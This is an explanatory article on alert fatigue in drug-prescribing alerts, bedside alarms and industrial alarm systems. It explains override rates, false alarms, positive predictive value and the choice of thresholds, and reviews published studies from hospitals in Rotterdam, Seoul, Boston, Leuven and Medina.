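# Alert Fatigue and Override Rates in Clinical and Industrial Safety Alarms

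## How a safety alarm works and what counts as an override

A safety alarm is a signal meant to make a person stop and check for a possible hazard. Hospitals and industrial plants use many of them. Prescribing software shows a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that interact, a bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and a refinery control screen flashes when a tank gets too full. People usually call these signals "alerts" in prescribing and "alarms" at the bedside and in control rooms.

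People who receive these signals often carry on regardless. The doctor confirms the order, the nurse finishes with another patient, or the operator silences the horn. Researchers call this overriding, and the override rate is the share of alerts that people override. The rate is high in prescribing. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average rates from 46% to 96%. Rates this high could result from careless staff or from careful staff working with bad alarms.

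### The steps of an alarm

An alarm has the same parts in any setting. A sensor or rule detects a condition, the condition crosses a threshold that somebody chose in advance, a signal appears, and a person interprets it and then acts or does not. In the process industries, ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as any audible or visible sign to the operator of a malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reproduces the definition in full. According to *Alarm Management*, a phrase-by-phrase commentary by the consultancy exida, the definition excludes limits that only log data or trigger an automatic control, messages for maintenance technicians, and signs of a normal state such as a closed valve.

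In prescribing, the detector is a rule. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the hospital pharmacist van der Sijs (2009) studied the ordering system she had helped introduce at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. The system used a Dutch national database of doses and drug interactions. If a doctor there prescribes an ACE inhibitor (a blood-pressure drug) for a patient who already takes a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water), the software compares the new order with the patient's other drugs, finds the pair in the database and shows an alert. The doctor accepts the alert by cancelling the order or changing it so that the alert no longer applies. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* defines overriding as continuing with the unchanged order.

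*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) includes a flow chart of how doctors respond to alerts. A doctor may not read the text, may misunderstand it, or may judge the case correctly and then select the wrong option. In the chart, overriding and cancelling can each be right or wrong, since cancelling a drug that the patient needs is also a medication error. Some overrides involve no decision at all. Van der Sijs later ran a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) worked through patient cases without knowing the real purpose of the study. Some said afterwards that they had not noticed an alert they had just overridden, and when two alerts appeared in one box, they often missed the second.

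At the bedside the detector is a physical sensor, such as a finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. When the reading falls below the limit, the monitor sounds, and a nurse who may be in another room has to decide whether to go. There is no order to confirm, so an override means leaving the alarm unanswered or silencing it without checking the patient. Staff can also deactivate alarms or turn their volume down. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, lists both behaviors along with late responses. An unanswered alarm is harder to interpret than a confirmed order, because the nurse may have forgotten it or may have seen through the door that the patient had only rolled over.

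In a plant the sensor might be a level gauge in a tank. When the level passes its high limit, a line appears in the alarm list on the operator's screen and a horn sounds. The operator acknowledges the alarm by pressing a control, which typically silences the horn and records that the operator received the signal. OPC Foundation's *3.1 Terms and definitions*, part of an industrial data-exchange standard, defines acknowledging as the action that confirms recognition of an alarm. Acknowledging does not change the level in the tank, and under OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, the alarm stays active as long as the condition exists, whether or not anyone has acknowledged it. The operator can also shelve an alarm, which means setting it aside for a time. An override in a control room is therefore an acknowledgement without reading the alarm or acting on it, or a decision to shelve or switch off an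 alarm that keeps coming back. During an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, the operator may have time to do little more than override them.

Even in prescribing, where the software keeps a log, researchers have to decide what to count. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* coded a response as meaningful only if the clinician took an action such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and grouped acknowledging, deferring and dismissing an alert as no action. But a doctor who dismisses an interaction alert may still have decided to monitor the patient more closely or explain which symptoms to report. Van der Sijs notes that her own counts missed such cases, and that a "clean" override rate would be lower.

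Logs can also undercount overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The software logged 182 of them as not overridden, but patients' records showed that many doctors had removed the order and then entered the same prescription again. When the researchers counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, the total rose to 355 of 382, or 93%.

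### From passive notice to interlock

Alarms also differ in how much they obstruct the user. A passive notice is a line of text or a coloured value that requires no response; the Seoul alerts were passive. A soft stop interrupts but lets the user continue, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action unless the user changes it or obtains an exception. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines hard stops as requiring that exception to come from a third party. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an example in which doctors had to telephone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests.

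The most restrictive safeguard is the interlock, which physically or electronically prevents an action while a condition is unsafe. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The user cannot phone someone for an exception and has to shut the door to proceed.

Studies define "hard stop" and "soft stop" differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer to move on, and "soft stop" for one that the prescriber can close without making a decision. Under the definition of Powers and colleagues, an alert that a prescriber can satisfy alone by ticking a box would be a soft stop. A claim that hard stops work, or that they do harm, therefore depends on which definition the writer uses.

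A gate is a check that an action or output must pass before it takes effect. Like a hard stop or an interlock, it blocks whatever fails the check. The main difference from a hard stop is that a gate checks every case, while a hard stop appears only in the few cases that a rule picks out. A pharmacist who must release each prescription acts as a gate, as does a filter that refuses some of an AI system's outputs before they reach anyone. The gate's equivalent of a false alarm is a false rejection, the refusal of something safe. A user can dismiss a false alarm at a soft stop with a click, but a false rejection blocks the action unless somebody reverses the decision.

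Some gates ask a person to approve each action, and these are weaker than their position on the scale suggests. ISA-18.2 calls such a request a "prompt", which exida's *when is an alarm not an alarm* defines as a notification that needs a timely response as part of normal operation, such as granting an authorization. Nothing abnormal has occurred, so the standard does not count it as an alarm. The standard also reserves "alert" for abnormal conditions that fall short of an alarm, a distinction that hospitals do not make. For the person at the screen, though, a prompt that always deserves a "yes" is much like an alarm that never matters, and the gate works only as long as that person looks before approving.

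How much an alarm should obstruct the user depends partly on the severity of the hazard. The hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted hard stops for critical events and less intrusive alerts for the rest. For critical conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, they would accept false alarms so that the system missed few real cases.

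### False alarms, useless alarms and mistaken overrides

An alarm is false when the hazard it warns of is not present. The most common bedside cause is patient movement, which disrupts the signal and makes the monitor show a fall in oxygen that never happened. In prescribing, an out-of-date medication list may cause the software to warn about a drug the patient no longer takes.

Other alarms are true but call for no action. A patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and then recovers. Two drugs interact, but one is a cream, or the patient has taken both for years without trouble. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* distinguishes these from false alarms by whether an alarm is technically correct and whether it is clinically relevant. The distinction matters when fixing the problem because a better sensor removes false alarms but not true ones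 that call for no action. The term "nuisance alarm" covers both kinds, and it may be impossible to tell from the signal alone which kind a person has received.

An override is mistaken when expert reviewers looking at the same case judge that the person was wrong to go ahead or ignore the alarm. They judge the quality of the decision, not what happened to the patient afterwards. Van der Sijs notes that a doctor can override for a bad reason and be right by accident, and she still counts such an override as unjustified.

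It follows that a reviewer has to judge the alert and the response separately, and McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, built a method for doing so. Park and colleagues applied a version of it to their 382 alerts, with these results:

| | Doctor's response appropriate | Doctor's response inappropriate | Reviewers could not decide |
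|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The 355 overrides are the 340 in the lower row and the 15 in the upper row. Reviewers thus thought that doctors were right in 96% of their overrides. However, doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that did matter, more than half. Neither figure can be worked out from the 93% override rate alone. In eight cases the alert was irrelevant and the doctor's response was wrong, so a useless alert can mislead a doctor as well as waste time.

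These figures probably overstate the share of useless alerts in the system as a whole, because the researchers picked 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode. Experts also had to judge whether an override was mistaken, and their agreement was only moderate on whether an alert was relevant and only fair on whether the response was appropriate.

### Alert fatigue as an explanation

The ACE-inhibitor alert in Rotterdam shows why even justified overrides can be a concern. The drug combination matters only when a patient already taking a diuretic starts the ACE inhibitor, and in most cases the drugs are started in the opposite order. The software showed the alert either way, and doctors at the hospital overrode it more often than any other drug-interaction alert. Most of those overrides were justified. In a simulation, van der Sijs gave residents a case where the combination did matter,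 and most handled it wrongly. She thinks the habit of justified overriding probably provoked the error. This is plausible, but the simulation had no comparison group of doctors without the habit.

This suspected process is called alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue at the bedside. A person who has received many alerts, most of them useless, pays less attention to the next one, even when it matters. Writers define it differently. Van der Sijs defines it as a mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and mental energy, and that can lead people to override relevant alerts without justification. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition based on behaviour, in which a doctor responds less to one type of alert after repeated exposure to it. Michels and colleagues found no agreed definition for the bedside, and 27 methods of measurement, 16 of them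 questionnaires. Much of that research therefore records how tired of alarms nurses say they are, which may not match how they respond.

A high override rate alone is not evidence of the mental state or the decline. A doctor who read every Seoul alert with full attention, and always agreed with the reviewers, would still have overridden roughly nine in ten. Useless alerts are not the only other explanation. Clinicians in the *Qualitative Study* said that they were more likely to click through an alert when busy with something urgent, such as admission orders, and that kind of time pressure can affect even the first alert of the day. Many residents in the Rotterdam simulation ignored alerts because they trusted that another doctor or a pharmacist had already dealt with the problem. It is therefore circular to use the override rate to prove fatigue and then use fatigue to explain the rate.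 *On the alert*, the report of a European workshop, says only that overriding "may be a symptom" of alert fatigue.

Better evidence of alert fatigue would be that doctors respond less to alerts as they see more of them, or that they override important alerts when neither they nor a panel can justify doing so. Van der Sijs proposed looking for these unjustified overrides together with many alerts, a high override rate and complaints from users. She found all of these in her hospital, but she also found doctors who were not bothered by the alerts and wanted none of them turned off.

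Plant engineers have the same concern. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) offers guidance on thresholds and delay times partly because nuisance alarms could impair an operator's awareness of abnormal situations and response to them. Better design can remove some of these alarms, but when the hazard is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good.

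## Why most alarms for rare hazards are false

Few measurements separate dangerous cases cleanly from safe ones. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that often goes with high pressure inside the eye. In their simplified example, pressures run from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The test's designer still has to choose a cutoff above which readings count as positive. A cutoff of 30 misses the diseased eyes with lower pressures and flags the healthy eyes with higher ones.

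The share of a safety alarm's alerts that are false depends on where the designer sets the threshold and how rare the hazard is.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical approach to this problem. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to measure how well radio receivers picked out signals from noise, and psychologists soon applied it to people, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) recount in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*. Under the theory, every case has one of four outcomes. If the hazard is present, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If the hazard is absent, the alarm either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

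Two rates describe how a detector performs. The detection rate, s, is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe cases that do. The miss rate is 1 − s, so a detector that catches 95% of hazards misses 5%. Similarly, the share of safe cases that don't set off the alarm is 1 − f.

An alarm's detection and false-alarm rates depend on its threshold and on how far apart the readings from dangerous and safe cases lie. Theorists call this separation the detector's sensitivity and often measure it as d′, the distance between the two average readings in standard deviations. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the detection rate.) A better sensor raises d′ and can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast-cancer screening. If radiologists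 follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is at least 5%, they might detect 80% of cancers and flag 20% of healthy women. If they lower the cutoff to 2%, they might detect 95% and flag 50%.

People without an agreed threshold for raising an alarm can differ widely in how often they raise one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks with ultrasound. The share of uncracked specimens that a technician flagged ranged from almost none to nearly all. Accuracy also varied widely from base to base, but that was a separate problem, and training technicians to detect cracks better would not by itself have given them a common threshold.

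### The effect of the base rate

A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, and neither rate gives the answer. The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on the base rate, b, the share of all checked cases in which the hazard is present:

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hits. The denominator adds the share that are false alarms, so it is the share of all cases that set off an alarm.

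Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and sounds in 5% of safe cases, and the hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real. This figure is easy to confuse with the 95% of hazards that the detector catches.

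Even if the detector caught all 100 hazards, the PPV would rise only to 2.0%, because safe cases vastly outnumber hazards and produce most of the alarms. Raising the PPV much further requires a lower false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, f must drop from 5% to about 0.095%, or roughly one false alarm per 1,050 safe cases.

A designer could make half of the alarms real by using a better detector or a higher threshold. If the readings from safe and dangerous cases both follow bell curves of the same width, the detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.3. Cutting f to 0.095% while keeping the 95% detection rate would take a d′ of about 4.75. Under the same assumption, raising the threshold on the original detector until half of the alarms are real would make it miss half of the hazards.

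The next table gives the PPV for other base rates and false-alarm rates, with the detection rate fixed at 95%.

| Hazard present in | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 case in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.94% | 8.7% |

When a hazard is rare, the share of alarms that are real (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is small and roughly equal to s × b / f. Here s is the detector's sensitivity, b is the hazard's base rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A hazard ten times rarer therefore needs a false-alarm rate ten times lower to keep the same PPV. A detector can do well in a trial where a tenth of the cases are dangerous and then produce almost only false alarms in ordinary use, where dangerous cases are much rarer.

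Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of collision warnings would be real, even from a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued this in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), the classic statement of the point for alarms. By then engineers had cheap, reliable radar and accurate algorithms for recognising an imminent crash, and some systems already achieved such rates.

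Security screening is a more extreme case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with the same rates as the example above, detecting 95% of bombs and giving false alarms on 5% of other bags. Swets and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every true one. By the formula, that ratio implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

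A second test makes a positive result more reliable, but most positives may still be false. Swets and colleagues also consider a company that screens its employees for HIV, which about 0.3% of them carry, and follows each positive result with a more conclusive test. By the 1991 estimates they cite, which describe the tests of that period, an employee who tested positive on both had only a 13% chance of being infected.

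An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful. In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1% to 1.9%, about nineteenfold, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. Checking all 5,090 alarms finds 95 hazards, while checking 5,090 cases at random would find about five on average.

### The threshold that costs least

Whether 54 checks are worth making to find one real hazard depends on the cost of a check and the loss from a miss. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's fable to explain a standard rule from weather forecasting. Let C be the cost of responding to a warning, L the loss if the hazard strikes and nobody has responded, and p the probability that the hazard is present. Issuing a warning costs C whether or not the hazard is present, while staying silent costs p × L on average. A warning should therefore be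 issued whenever p is greater than C / L.

They put rough prices on the story. Six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each, which makes C $60, and a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, which makes L $600. The boy should call out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. With that threshold, as many as 90% of his warnings could be false and he would still be serving the village well. (They call this share of warnings the "false alarm rate", a common usage that is easy to confuse with f, the share of safe cases that set off an alarm.)

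To apply the rule to a sensor, a designer has to translate a probability into a reading. The link is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a given reading occurs in dangerous cases divided by how often it occurs in safe ones. Combining the cost rule with the base rate, the alarm should sound when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C / (L − C))

With the village's costs and a wolf on 1 day in 1,000, the right-hand side is 999 × 1/9, or 111. The boy should call out only at a sight that is more than 111 times as common on days with a wolf as on days without one. Nobody can set the threshold from costs alone, because it also depends on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make this point to philosophers who argue that scientists should demand more or less evidence depending on how serious an error would be. Swets and colleagues calculate that the differences in HIV rates between populations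 would move the best threshold from a likelihood ratio of 3,000 to about 1, even if the costs stayed the same.

The rule also applies to the detector in the worked example. If the readings follow bell curves, a 95% detection rate with 5% false alarms puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1. The weakest readings that set off the alarm are as likely in a safe case as in a dangerous one, so the chance of a hazard behind them is still 1 in 1,000. Sounding the alarm for those readings is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a check. The higher threshold, at which half of the alarms are real, has a likelihood ratio of about 224 and is the best choice only if a miss is about five and a half times as bad as a check. For many safety hazards, a miss is far worse than that. When a hazard is rare and serious, a well-chosen threshold will often produce mostly false alarms,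 so a high proportion of false alarms does not show that the threshold was set badly.

Designers nonetheless have reasons to set thresholds lower than the rule recommends. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, note that designers usually take a fail-safe approach and try to minimise misses, so most decision aids are prone to false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues, purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, add that designers often fail to consider the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses.

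The cost rule suggests why the habit persists. It assumes that one party bears both costs, but a manufacturer may face blame or a lawsuit for a miss, while a false alarm takes a few seconds of somebody else's time. For the manufacturer, C is close to zero, and so is the threshold that minimises its expected cost. This is an inference from the incentives, and the motive would be hard to separate from an honest wish to avoid accidents, since both would lower the threshold.

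The time spent responding to alarms can add up to more than the designer expects. When a wind-shear alarm leads one aircraft to circle a busy airport before landing, the extra traffic can strain controllers for several hours. The FAA once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they seriously distracted pilots and controllers.

The rule also assumes that people respond to every warning. Roulston and Smith instead let the share of people who comply fall as more of the warnings turn out false. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put it near zero. The UK's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. The match is suggestive at most, because Roulston and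 Smith chose their compliance curve for its simplicity and say that the real one is poorly understood.

In their more realistic version, raising the threshold helps less with rare hazards. If confident forecasts are uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms, it cuts the expected loss by less than 5%, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. Experiments are needed to show how far real people ignore unreliable alarms, but if they do, no choice of threshold makes up for a detector that cannot distinguish hazardous cases from safe ones.

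### Many checks on the same case

So far each case has faced one check. In practice, prescribing software compares a new order with every other drug on the patient's list, and a control room has a separate limit for each of many sensors. If n checks are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of f, the chance that a perfectly safe case sets off at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If each independent check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 checks, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. With a 1% rate, the chance is 18% for 20 checks and 40% for 50. To keep the overall rate at 5% with 20 checks, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%. The same arithmetic applies to a gate that runs many tests on each output of an AI system.

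The number of drug pairs to check for interactions grows faster than the number of drugs. Five drugs form 10 pairs, and ten drugs form 45. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of triggering a useless alert, a patient on five drugs would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and a patient on ten drugs about a 36% chance.

Designers may find each alarm acceptable when they test it alone, but together the alarms can produce too many false ones. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) raises this concern for cars, to which manufacturers were adding separate warnings for frontal collisions, lane departures and vehicles in the blind spot. Adding alarms does not change the PPV of the existing ones, but the driver hears false alarms more often.

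Real checks are rarely independent. Two drugs from the same class may trigger the same warnings, and one loose sensor can upset several readings at once. When checks tend to fail together, fewer safe cases set off an alarm, but each of those cases sets off more of them. With 20 independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of safe cases would set off an alarm. If the checks always failed together, only 5% would, but each would set off 20 alarms. The formula for independent checks can therefore badly overstate how many safe cases produce an alarm, but n × f still gives the average number of false alarms per safe case, which is 1 here either way.

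Checks can also be combined in the opposite way, so that the alarm sounds only when two independent detectors agree. If each has the rates from the worked example, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 95% to about 90%. The PPV for a hazard present in 1 case in 1,000 rises from 1.9% to about 27%. Independence matters even more here, because requiring agreement does not reduce false alarms if both detectors make the same mistakes.

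### Hazards that do not fit a yes or no

The formulas treat a hazard as either present or absent, but many hazards are a matter of degree. The main example in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* is air traffic control, where the FAA rule it uses defines a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. But when many aircraft are climbing and descending, a controller may see two planes 8 miles apart as needing urgent action, because they could close the gap while the controller is busy elsewhere. In level cruise, two planes 6 miles apart may cause little concern. The paper proposes scoring each event from 0 to 1 by how much of a hazard it is, and computing hits and false alarms from those scores. This is more realistic, but someone has to choose the scale, and its proponents concede that such choices can look somewhat arbitrary.

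The PPV therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as the hazard. Nearly every interaction alert is true if the hazard is "these two drugs appear together in the interaction database", but few are if it is "this patient needs a different prescription". Reviewers found most of the Seoul emergency-department alerts irrelevant to the patient, although nothing suggests that the software misapplied its rules. A vendor and a doctor can correctly quote very different PPVs for the same system.

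Cars, like hospitals, have alarms that are true but useless. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones. False alarms go off at random and make no sense to the driver. Unnecessary alarms go off when a situation meets the algorithm's criteria for a hazard but the driver sees no danger. For example, a warning about a parked car on a bend is unnecessary if the driver is already steering around it.

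A collision warning that sounds earlier gives the driver more time to brake, but it is also more likely to be false, because the other car may turn off or speed up and end the threat without any action by the driver. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this as a fundamental trade-off in collision warning systems. Even a perfect sensor would not remove it, since the uncertainty is about what will happen next.

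Finally, operators' own actions can change the base rate, as Meyer and Bitan (2002) point out in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*. An operator who notices a rising tank level early and slows the flow leaves fewer high levels for the alarm to detect. If a skilled operator prevents nine out of ten hazards in this way, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, and the PPV of the same detector falls from 1.9% to 0.19%. Of two plants with identical alarms, the one with a much higher share of false alarms may therefore be the better run.

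## How often prescribers override drug alerts, and how often they are right

Even a careful doctor will override most alerts for a rare hazard, so a high override rate does not show how many overrides are mistakes. To find out, researchers have to review patients' records and judge each override. They have done this mostly for drug-interaction alerts, and their results vary even more than the override rates.

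### The measured rates

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that doctors override an average of 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their paper, posted as a preprint before peer review, is a meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies. They found 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often doctors accepted or overrode alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%, with an interval from 85% to 95%.

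Neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and a single hospital can lie far outside it. The 2024 analysis reports an I² of 100%, which means that practically all of the variation between studies is estimated to come from real differences rather than chance. When hospitals differ this much, the average depends heavily on which studies the researchers include, which is probably why the two results are ten points apart.

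Many of the individual studies count alerts and overrides in software logs. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted the interaction alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors placed 92,272 drug orders that year, which set off 7,098 alerts. They overrode 6,551 of these, or 92%. The system's reports gave no detail on the other 547, so the researchers could not tell what the doctors did after accepting them. The researchers also did not track patient outcomes.

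Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in one English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts of all kinds. This figure is lower than Medina's, which may be due to differences in the wards or the software. The observer's presence may also have lowered it, since people tend to take more care when watched.

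### Why the rate differs between hospitals

Part of the difference comes from which alerts a hospital lets its doctors override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. The software there sorted drug interactions into three levels. At level 1, for life-threatening interactions, prescribers had to stop the interacting drug before they could continue. At level 2, they could cancel the order or override the alert and pick a reason from a list. Level 3 warnings did not interrupt them. Every override therefore came from level 2. The software produced 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, and prescribers overrode 60.2% of them. A hospital that includes blocked orders in its total will have a lower override rate than one that leaves them out, even if their doctors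 behave identically.

Override rates can be high even for the most serious alerts. At University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, an expert group sorts drug interactions into "very severe", "severe" and "other". To override a very severe alert, a doctor has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 of these alerts over two years. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. The rate varied by drug combination. It was 94.5% for certain cholesterol drugs combined with certain antifungals, but 43.4% for a group of sedatives and antipsychotics combined with antibiotics that can disturb the heart rhythm.

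Repeated alerts raise the override rate. Suppose a doctor sees ten alerts about new drug combinations, accepts four and overrides six, for an override rate of 60%. The four accepted alerts do not come back, because those patients are not taking the combination. The other six patients renew their prescriptions three times each, and the software shows the alert every time. If the doctor overrides those alerts too, the log will contain 24 overrides out of 28 alerts, or 86%, even though the doctor has not changed any decisions.

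In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs, each additional alert made an override more likely. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the software alerted on refills as well as new prescriptions, and a clinician has less reason to switch a patient who is doing well. Clinicians accepted the alert more often when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription. Alert fatigue could also make overrides rise with repeated alerts, and workload may add to the effect, so the rise does not by itself show whether clinicians are tired of the alerts or have a clinical reason to override them.

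The software's definition of acceptance can affect the override rate more than any of these factors. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). The software recorded these responses as overrides because the doctors did not cancel the order. If those 3,949 responses counted as acceptances, the hospital's override rate would fall from 92% to 37%. Whether they should count depends on whether the doctors did what they said they would, which a log of clicks does not record.

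The vendor's choices also affect override rates. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in a commercial prescribing system than in an older one.

### Checking overrides against patients' records

In the Boston study, Slight and colleagues checked whether overrides were appropriate. They picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 interaction alerts, and drew eight overrides at random from each. This gave them 496 overrides, about 3% of the total. A physician and a pharmacist then compared the drug pairs with published evidence and several interaction databases. They counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of certain serious effects, and as appropriate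 if, for example, one of the drugs was a cream or an eye drop.

By this standard, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate. The most common danger among the other 158 was a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), for example from combining sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, with tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate. Another 34 overrides raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a reaction to too much serotonin in the nervous system, and 26 raised the risk of heart problems.

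The researchers then read the patients' charts to see whether prescribers had done what they said they would do in their reasons for the appropriate overrides. They set a deadline for each kind of monitoring. The prescriber had to order a clotting test within three weeks of an interaction involving warfarin, a blood thinner, and a test within three days of one involving methotrexate. Prescribers had said they would monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, and they did so in 43 (35.5%). They had said they would adjust the dose in 35, and did so in 21. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 67 of 143 cases, and nurses in 49 of 59.

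Overall, prescribers acted as intended in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. The share of overrides that were appropriate drops from 68% to 43% if the prescriber must also follow through. A missing test is not always a lapse, because the patient may have had it with a provider outside the hospitals' network. But the drop is large enough to cast doubt on override reasons as evidence, including the 60% of Medina overrides in which doctors promised to monitor the patient or change the dose.

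The choice of prescribers also affects these figures, because the sample includes only those who overrode alerts most often. They may be the least careful, in which case the 68% understates how often prescribers in general are right. But they may also be specialists whose patients need unusual drug combinations, and the figure could then be too high. It isn't possible to tell which from this sample without data on prescribers who overrode less.

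At Leuven, hospital pharmacists checked overrides as part of their daily work. They reviewed 14,320 overrides of very severe alerts and sent the doctor a recommendation in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. Van De Sijpe and colleagues count the 96.8% of overrides that led to no recommendation as appropriate, because the pharmacists thought that the interaction was irrelevant or that the doctor had good grounds for the override.

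So few overrides needed correction mostly because the software raised many unnecessary alerts. Half of the alerts were about taking two blood thinners together, which can cause serious bleeding. Hospital doctors often switch patients from one blood thinner to another, for example around an operation, and the software raised an alert whenever both drugs appeared within a 14-day window, even if the patient never took them at the same time. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these alerts, usually explaining that the treatments did not overlap. Another third of the alerts were about pairs of drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. The software did not check the patient's latest electrocardiogram, so it raised alerts even when the result was normal.

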